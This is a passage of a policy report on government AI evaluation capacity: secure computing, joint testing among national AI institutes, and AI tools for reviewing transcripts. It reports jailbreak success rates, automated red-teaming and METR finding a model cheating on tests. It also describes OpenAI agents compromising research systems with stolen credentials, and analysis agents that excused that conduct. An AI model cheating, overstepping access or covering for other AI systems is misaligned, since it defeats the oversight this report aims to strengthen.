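The consortium also supported only open, publishable research. The National Science and Technology Council judged this inadequate for cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, the subjects an AI crisis is most likely to involve. In the power-grid example, the test files might include secret intelligence about the attackers. Isambard-AI and the machines in the National AI Research Resource serve many outside researchers, so a planner should assume that secret files cannot go on them unless a security official confirms otherwise.

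The hardest problem is the donors' conflicts of interest. None of the consortium's members stood to lose much if a particular drug failed, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon now develop their own AI models. If one of them hosted tests of its own model or a rival's, it would know when the testing began and how large it was, even if it never looked at the files. It could also delay the work and blame a technical fault. Even if it behaved perfectly, outsiders might doubt the results.

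A body can avoid most of this by running sensitive tests on public machines. Europe's publicly funded supercomputers offer some evidence that this is practical. By December 2020 their partnership, PRACE, had reviewed 83 COVID-19 proposals and given 30 projects more than 500 million processor-core hours, according to HPCwire's *PRACE boosts support to COVID-19 research* (2020). As a backup, the body should hold contracts with two cloud companies, so it can move the work if one company has a stake in the result.

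Britain has an extra reason to keep a core of public computing power. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, told an event for parliamentarians that foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the computing infrastructure in Britain (University of Oxford, 2026). The White House has asked American developers once before to withhold new models from UK AISI. It could put similar pressure on American cloud companies, though it has no obvious reason to do so over routine testing of open-weight models.

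### Secure machines for secret work

Some tests need a closed model's weights on a government machine, either because testers must examine the model's internal workings or because the test questions are secret. That machine would attract foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes giving CAISI+, its enlarged version of the American centre, an air-gapped computer (one not connected to outside networks) that could resist the most capable state attackers. CAISI+ would use the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive tests.

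The secure machine could be fairly small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. If the chips performed as in the worked example, 128 would finish the test in just over a day and 512 in eight hours. Arranging security takes longer than getting the chips. Under the memo's timetable, planning and procurement would begin at once, but construction would not start for 12 to 18 months.

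One argument against building a government computer is that putting a copy of a model on it would give thieves a second target. The memo cites researchers who think that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A developer might also refuse to supply a copy. Testers could work at the developer's site instead, but then the company under investigation would control the computer, and testers could not use it for secret questions. When those questions involve nuclear weapons or intelligence about an attacker, a government computer is probably worth the risk.

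President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which also ordered the expert reserve, could lead to more secure computing. The White House gave senior officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. As with the reserve, the Commerce Department has no guaranteed say in the roadmap. But the memorandum's definition of the national security enterprise covers other agencies with a national security role, so the AI centre has grounds to ask for guaranteed hours on any new machine.

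New facilities will take years, so for now the centre's best option is a classified computer at an Energy laboratory. The centre should choose one laboratory and practise with an open-weight model, recording how long it takes to get approval, transfer and load the weights, and run the first test. If this takes three weeks, the plan should allow at least that long before ministers receive an answer.

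## Sharing work among AI institutes in different countries

A body that is short of testers or secure computers may be able to borrow them from an ally. Ten governments' AI technical bodies already belong to a network that runs joint tests. Those tests show that institutes can divide a large evaluation among themselves, but also that their results can differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The network and its members

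The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched on 21 November 2024 at a meeting in San Francisco, according to its mission statement (2024). Its members are bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, plus the European Commission, whose AI Office takes part.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became the coordinator, and the members focused on the science of testing.

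Their main product in 2026 was guidance. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

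Shared methods would save time in a crisis, because institutes that already set up tests the same way have less to negotiate. But the network's published work is about methods, and none of it obliges members to help each other in an emergency.

### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, and their experts met weekly. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public question sets covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The tests were easy for the model, but the aim was to learn how to work together.

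On the mathematics questions, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's first test and 96.4 per cent in the American one. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in the maximum answer length and in how the software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

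The reading scores ranged from 73.3 per cent in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, mostly because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions to the model. An official who saw only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do.

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. All nine members other than the United States took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff knew. The first account appeared in February 2025, less than three months after the network's launch, and the full report followed in June.

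*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

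Judging the answers was harder than running the tests. The exercise used another AI model as the judge, and the model's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, sometimes because of national law. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada because the copyright had expired there.

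The third exercise tested AI agents. The same nine members took part, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results in July 2025, five months after the first account of the second exercise. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one of the two models behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent.

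Britain led the other strand, on hacking. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same basic test to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, such as the software tools available to the agent. Institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. This is the best precedent for sharing work in a crisis, because the institutes checked that their set-ups matched before they divided the work.

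Even so, the test environment had faults. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a filename as "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In an emergency, such errors could lead testers to judge a dangerous model safe.

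One finding was that uncertainty about the models' success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. If the same holds for an institute's own tests, the institute could save time in a crisis by running five attempts instead of ten, which would halve the computing. Testing for rare behaviour would still need far more runs.

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes then tested three models on 11 office tasks, such as setting up accounts for new employees, to see whether agents leaked private data. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. The best model completed tasks correctly and safely in 39 per cent of Singapore's runs and 8 per cent of South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in the test set-up and the software around the agent.

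Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order. In a crisis, each institute should therefore test a familiar model alongside the suspect one and report how much their scores differ. That comparison is more likely to hold across countries than either score alone.

The institutes would also need to publish more specific results. In the second exercise, they named the two models but did not say which got which score, and in the third they did not name the models. Leaving out names is fine for research on methods, but a minister deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know which one failed.

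### Links between pairs of countries

Britain and the United States have the oldest agreement. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum under which their institutes would share information, run at least one joint test and explore exchanging staff. Late that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, before each model's release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the institutes published a joint report on each model.

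The American and British institutes tested o1 on different sets of hacking challenges. o1 beat every other model in the comparison on the American set, but another model did better on the British set. Both results could be right, because the sets differed in content and difficulty. In a crisis, using two sets helps answer a broad question, such as whether a model is a better hacker than its predecessors. If officials need one number quickly, the institutes should agree on one set.

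Relations have since become less predictable. A September 2025 technology agreement promised closer work between the institutes, but the United States suspended talks on it three months later over a trade dispute. In June 2026 the Trump administration also stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments.

The halt may not prevent the centre from sharing work privately, but there is no public evidence either way. The centre was still on the network's list of members in July. Other institutes can no longer check their results against the centre's published ones. Published scores were never enough to explain why results disagreed, and in the first joint test the institutes needed each other's code and logs. UK AISI should ask the centre to confirm in writing whether it may still share these.

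Britain has also renewed its agreement with Canada. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published in October, the two countries promise to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so a planner should not yet count on Canadian staff.

### What institutes could pool

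Test suites are the easiest to share, because copying them takes almost no effort. The hacking strand of the third exercise used software that the American centre had written, even though the United States did not take part. Results are nearly as easy to share if they come with the logs and settings.

Specialists can often help without travelling. A Kenyan reviewer can judge answers in Kiswahili from Nairobi, and a Japanese engineer can read logs in Tokyo, provided the developer and both governments agree. Sharing computing power would help mainly with open-weight models.

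Sharing shifts across time zones could make round-the-clock work much easier. In winter, Singapore could cover 9am to 5pm local time, London the next eight hours and Ottawa the eight after that, from noon to 8pm, so nobody would work at night. By the earlier estimate, one round-the-clock seat takes just under five people, so each institute would need to supply fewer than two.

How much institutes save by dividing a test among them depends on how much coordination it takes. Suppose five institutes would each spend ten person-weeks on the same test, or 50 in total. If they instead divide one test and each spend two person-weeks on coordination, they use 20 in total, ten for the test and ten for coordination.

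| Arrangement | Total person-weeks | Time with two people at each institute |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute runs the whole test | 50 | 5 weeks |
| They divide the test | 20 | 2 weeks |
| They divide it, and a second institute repeats each part | 30 | 3 weeks |
| They divide it, but each spends eight weeks on coordination | 50 | 5 weeks |

The third arrangement is probably best when there is time, given how many errors the joint tests uncovered. It takes ten more person-weeks than simple division but still saves 20. If ministers need an answer in two weeks, the institutes could repeat only the parts most likely to affect the decision.

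Sharing is a poor choice for small tests. If a test takes one institute two person-weeks, five institutes would use 10 person-weeks running it separately but 12 dividing it between them. The saving of 30 person-weeks in the example also assumes that all five would otherwise have run the test. If only two would have, they would have used 20 person-weeks in total, the same as the shared version. Sharing would still give the other three countries an answer and give the first two theirs sooner.

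### Why help may not arrive

If a widely used model failed in every member country at once, each institute would be briefing its own ministers and advising its own companies, so borrowing staff would be harder. But several institutes would need the same test, which is when dividing the work saves the most effort. A plan should therefore rely on allies to share work they would be doing anyway, and treat any borrowed staff as a bonus.

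Most members are also small. Even the American centre has only about 30 people, and some of the others may have nobody to spare after sending one person to coordination meetings. An institute could promise just one specific task, such as reviewing 200 answers in its own language within two days.

Classified evidence is harder to share. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia already have ways to exchange secrets because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other six members would need separate arrangements. Even unclassified work can be sensitive. AISI reports that Canada's institute favours openness about how evaluators work but would withhold hacking and weapons test data and the details of jailbreaks. The network could prepare two versions of each result, one with the full logs for members allowed to see them and one with only the conclusions and their uncertainty.

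Each developer also decides for itself which governments may test its models. The interruption to UK AISI's access in September 2026 showed how quickly access can change. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. Access has since returned, but five institutes cannot divide a test if only two may use the model. An American order like the one in June, which cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, could also exclude allied testers unless it exempted them. Testing agreements should therefore name the foreign institutes that may take part in testing during an emergency.

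Governments also want different things from cooperation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American centre's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and says the centre will keep advocating for US interests. A government with these aims can be a good partner, especially for testing a Chinese open-weight model, but it has less reason to help if the suspect model comes from one of its own leading companies.

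In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mandatory testing could ease the access problem if the rules let institutes work together. The later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Neither statement provides staff whom an institute could call on at short notice.

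### How outbreak and nuclear teams share help

Two older schemes already have arrangements for much of what the AI network has yet to work out. One is the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which began in 2000 and links hundreds of public health institutions under the coordination of the World Health Organization (WHO). A country with an outbreak asks WHO for help, WHO sends the partner institutions a description of the work, and they offer suitable experts. In its first 13 years, GOARN took part in 137 missions to 79 countries and territories, or about ten a year.

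The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET) for nuclear and radiological emergencies. Roughly 40 countries have registered teams or laboratories for jobs such as finding a lost radioactive source or estimating a patient's dose. Some travel to the scene, while others help from their own countries, as most AI testers would. Countries have called on RANET far less often than on GOARN, because serious radiation accidents are rare. Peru made a typical request in 2012, after an industrial radiation source injured workers.

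RANET's legal basis is a 1986 convention on assistance in nuclear emergencies, which governments agreed within months of the Chernobyl disaster. It settles in advance several questions that would otherwise delay help:

| Question | GOARN | RANET | AI network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can each member offer? | Partners join in advance and offer experts for each request | Countries register specific teams and laboratories | No published register |
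| How does a country ask? | Through WHO, which circulates a description of the work | Through the IAEA, with a standard form and then an agreed action plan | No published procedure |
| Who pays? | Usually the employer pays the salary and WHO pays travel and living costs | The helper offers the work free or agrees repayment | No published rule |
| What protects the helpers? | Experts usually work under WHO's legal status | The convention gives immunity for official work, though countries can opt out | No published protection |

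GOARN, the outbreak response network, offers better evidence on how often experts will deploy abroad, and RANET, the radiation emergency network, offers better evidence on how to write the rules. Neither shows that mutual aid works when every country needs help at once, because most outbreaks and radiation accidents affect a few countries and leave the rest free to help. COVID-19 was a closer parallel to a widespread AI failure, and it kept many public health experts busy at home.

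A register would be the most useful of these rules to copy. Each AI institute could list two or three jobs it can do, its staff's languages and clearances, and a phone number that someone answers at night. A one-page request form could state the question, the exact model version, the level of secrecy, the deadline and who may see the results.

Payment should be easy to settle. At the earlier estimate of £640 per person per day, lending two UK AISI staff for two weeks would cost £12,800. Each institute could pay its own costs for the first month, which would avoid an argument over small sums.

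Testers who work from their own country need legal protection, though not immunity from arrest abroad. An institute that tests a model's hacking skills on a partner's computers could break the computer misuse laws of the partner's country. A mistaken result could also cost a developer a lot of money. The institutes should agree who authorises each test, who answers legal claims and how they will protect a company's confidential files.

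A treaty on sharing this work could take years, so two institutes should start with a short written agreement. Britain and Canada are good candidates, because they have just renewed their partnership and can already exchange secret intelligence. They could practise by giving each other 48 hours' notice to test an open-weight model. Each would run half the tasks and repeat a tenth of the other's. If the repeated scores differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes would have found a fault in their set-ups before having to rely on them in an emergency.

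## Using AI tools to extend a small staff

If its allies have no testers to spare, a body can still start using AI agents within minutes. Agents can now do part of almost every stage of an evaluation or investigation, from writing the test to drafting the report. How much they add to a small staff's capacity depends mainly on how long people take to check their output.

### What the tools can do in an evaluation

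An evaluator first needs test code, which sets up the task, gives the model its instructions and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists ready-made components for much of this, and a coding agent can assemble them into a first version of a test from a written description. The institute has also released a playbook of its engineering methods, described in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Staff could give the playbook to an agent as instructions. A specialist still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

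Running the test thousands of times takes very little staff time. Another AI model can grade the answers, though AI judges make mistakes, as the joint test in ten languages showed. Automated red-teaming similarly uses software to generate many attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and a grader to pick out the replies that look harmful. A biologist or network engineer then has to judge whether those replies would help an attacker.

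AI saves the most time by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did during each attempt at a task. The UK AI Security Institute notes that transcripts can show why an agent failed, including bugs and refusals that hide what it could do. The institute and Meridian Labs, a software group, built a free tool for this called Inspect Scout. A user writes a question, such as whether the agent refused the task, and an AI model answers it for every transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can handle thousands of transcripts and compare its verdicts with examples that people have labelled.

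METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, used AI in 2025 to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of the model cheating on tests, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A tester who looked only at the scores could have counted those cases as successes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face used AI agents to search its logs after the July attack. Its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents worked out the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that the work took hours instead of days.

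Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had to explain the actions of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the full report by METR (2026). Semafor compared the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 45 years of full-time work to read that much.

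The three-person team spent six days at OpenAI and used AI for most of the transcript reading. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have got through about 0.2 per cent of the transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

Semafor reports that the analysis agents sometimes took the point of view of the agents under investigation and excused their conduct. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, so adding an AI reviewer made the error worse.

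Some of the evidence was also unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed (faked). An accurate AI summary of a fake transcript can still mislead investigators, so they need to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not have altered.

AI saves less time when an investigation depends on interviews and negotiation. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic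 in October 2026* (2026).

### Measured gains

The best figures on work like that of an AI technical body come from a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in March, and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the period, so a better choice of tasks may explain some of the improvement.

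Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The time saved depends heavily on those rates. Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to explain to an agent and 30 minutes to check, and a person does the whole task if the agent fails. At a 79 per cent success rate, the average staff time falls from three hours to about 1.4. At 46 per cent it falls to 2.4 hours, and at 25 per cent it stays at three. In a crisis, a director could let agents watch test runs for faults but should probably have an engineer set up an unfamiliar open-weight model.

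Controlled studies have found smaller and less consistent gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises several of them. In a laboratory, programmers finished a short, well-defined task 55.8 per cent faster with AI. In trials covering 4,867 developers at three companies, AI users completed 26 per cent more tasks, and the least experienced gained most. But 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025.

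Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its trial of experienced programmers with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tools have improved considerably since then.

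A trial with social scientists may be a better guide to investigation work, because they also collect, clean and analyse data. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 researchers its coding agent for two months. After six months they had started 14 per cent more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the final effect could be larger. The report of no increase in papers is more credible because Anthropic sells the agent and would have benefited from reporting an increase.

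Practice with the tools also seems to matter. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent did not help a company's developers complete more tasks or work faster, and a major reason was their inexperience with agents. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) found in a trial that product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the hardest one. A body should therefore have its staff and reservists use the tools outside a crisis and record which tasks the tools speed up.

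Government figures are weaker evidence. In a British trial that ended in early 2025, public-sector programmers estimated that AI assistants saved them 56 minutes a day, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Dubach (2026) notes that the experienced programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down.

The most useful study for a director is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which covers whole organisations. It followed 718 firms and found that coding agents increased the amount of code written by 30 per cent. The number of finished pieces of software did not rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The main obstacle was review, because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. A French article on the study, *Les agents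 IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49 per cent.

### How much a staff of 30 would gain

A formula known as Amdahl's law explains why faster tools may do little for finished work. If tools make a share p of the work s times faster, the total speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an evaluation normally takes 100 hours of staff time, and AI tools make 60 hours of that work ten times faster, cutting it to six hours. People still spend 40 hours choosing the test, checking results, talking to the developer and deciding what to tell ministers. The total is now 46 hours, so the evaluation goes about 2.2 times as fast. A staff of 30 could do about as much work as 65 people without the tools.

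Even if the tools were instant, the 40 hours of human work would limit the staff's output to that of 75 people. Making the tools 100 times faster instead of ten would raise output only from that of 65 people to that of 74. Keeping them at ten times faster but giving them ten of the 40 human hours would raise it to 81. A director may therefore gain more from agreeing a standard report format with ministers before a crisis than from buying a faster model.

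The calculation also assumes that AI creates no extra checking. The next table adds some.

| Extra checking per 100 hours of original work | New total | Speed-up | Equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 hours | 2.2 | 65 |
| 10 hours | 56 hours | 1.8 | 54 |
| 20 hours | 66 hours | 1.5 | 45 |
| 30 hours | 76 hours | 1.3 | 39 |
| 54 hours | 100 hours | 1.0 | 30 |

If the 40 hours of human work grew by 49 per cent, as review time reportedly did in the firms, the result would be close to that in the third row. A 50 per cent increase in output is still a large gain for a body with 30 people. The gain disappears when each hour of automated work needs 54 minutes of extra checking. Tools also do not shorten a shift in which someone must be available to a control room all night.

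The tools also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about one and a half times the daily cost of an American government tester. If 30 people used that much for the 20 working days of a four-week crisis, the bill would be $1.44 million, or 14 per cent of the American centre's $10 million annual budget. The centre should reserve the most expensive models for tasks they do clearly better than cheaper ones.

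### What could go wrong in a crisis

The company that makes the tool may be the one under investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI supplied the equivalent of $400,000 in credits for the AI that the investigators used during their six days on site. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour had also analysed the transcripts. They thought this might be acceptable now but would fail if models were secretly cooperating.

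The objection is strong for any investigation into whether a model deceives people. It matters less when investigators want to know which server an attacker reached, because a person can check the answer against network records. The developer could also learn what investigators suspect by reading the questions they send to its model. A contract should forbid the developer's incident team and lawyers from seeing those questions.

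Access to a tool can end suddenly, as it did for users of two Anthropic models in June. A developer may also restrict a model without a government order. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused some training for two weeks. Those steps affected OpenAI's own research, but a company that found a similar fault in a model it sells might well withdraw it from customers, including the government.

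Using two models to check transcripts gives less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10 per cent of harmful transcripts. Together they will miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same transcripts. In that case, the second model catches nothing extra and creates false confidence. This is more likely with two models from the same developer, though models from different developers can also make similar mistakes if their training data is similar.

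AI tools can also make mistakes faster than staff can deal with them. If 50 of 10,000 transcripts show harmful behaviour, a tool that finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will produce 244 warnings. At 15 minutes each, one person can check them in about a week and a half. If the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent, it will produce 1,040 warnings, and ministers will have made their decision before the six and a half weeks of checking are over.

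Tired staff may respond by checking less carefully. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after they started using agents. The same happened in a comparison group without agents, so the tools may not be the cause. A director should still record how long reviewers spend on each finding, because a sudden drop could mean they have stopped reading closely.

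Staff cannot paste classified evidence into an ordinary commercial service, so the body needs an approved model on a classified network, with the testing software already installed. That model may be several versions old, since each update needs security approval. Staff who have only used the newest tools on the open internet may be much slower on the classified system.

### Remedies and their costs

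Keeping accounts with at least two developers costs little until the body uses them. If an investigation used $400,000 of AI, running everything through both developers' models would raise the bill to $800,000. Having the second model recheck a tenth of the transcripts would add only about $40,000 at similar prices. The body should pay for the tools itself whenever it is investigating the supplier. A $400,000 bill would be 4 per cent of the American centre's budget, or less than 1 per cent of UK AISI's.

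The body should also keep an open-weight model on machines it controls. No company can switch that model off or see what staff ask it, and staff can use it to analyse attack logs that commercial models might refuse. Renting eight chips at the earlier rate of $3 an hour would cost about $210,000 a year, or $16,000 for a four-week crisis. For classified work, the body would need to own approved machines.

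The main disadvantage of open models is that the leading ones are still several months behind closed models on cyber skills. They are good enough for sorting logs but may not be good enough for understanding an attack by a newer model. Some governments may also refuse to let a Chinese model read sensitive files, even on a computer with no outside connection. Before a crisis, the body should decide which models it may use.

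Known-answer checks test the tools on material that staff already understand. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality* (2026), which used AI agents as research assistants, tested every analysis script on positive and negative examples before applying it to the real results. A separate program then checked each published number against the original logs. An AI body could run known-answer checks by mixing transcripts from past incidents in with new ones, which would test the tool under real conditions.

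Labelling 200 old transcripts at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or about $20,000 of staff time at the earlier rate. If 50 of them show harmful behaviour and the tool finds all 50, it could still miss up to about 6 per cent of harmful cases. If it finds 45, the true share missed could be between 3 and 22 per cent. Staff should also count the harmful cases that two models both miss, to check whether the models share a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute has published a statistical method for judging how reliable AI graders are, which other bodies could use.

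Testing the tool on old cases cannot show whether it would catch behaviour that nobody has seen before. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts it marked as harmless. As with repeated test runs, finding nothing wrong in 300 transcripts would put the share wrongly marked as harmless below about 1 per cent. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks for one person. In a shorter crisis, staff could read 60 in 15 hours, but finding nothing wrong would then only put the share below about 5 per cent.

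Briefings should mark which findings a person has checked. Otherwise, an early mistake can spread through later work. This happened in October, when OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts because of one sign error. The error also undermined other results that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI.

Before relying on any of these arrangements, the body should spend a day working without its main AI supplier. Staff would load the open-weight model, run the known-answer checks and analyse an old incident, while someone records the delays. If getting the model to work takes all day, the crisis plan should name an engineer to keep it running all year.
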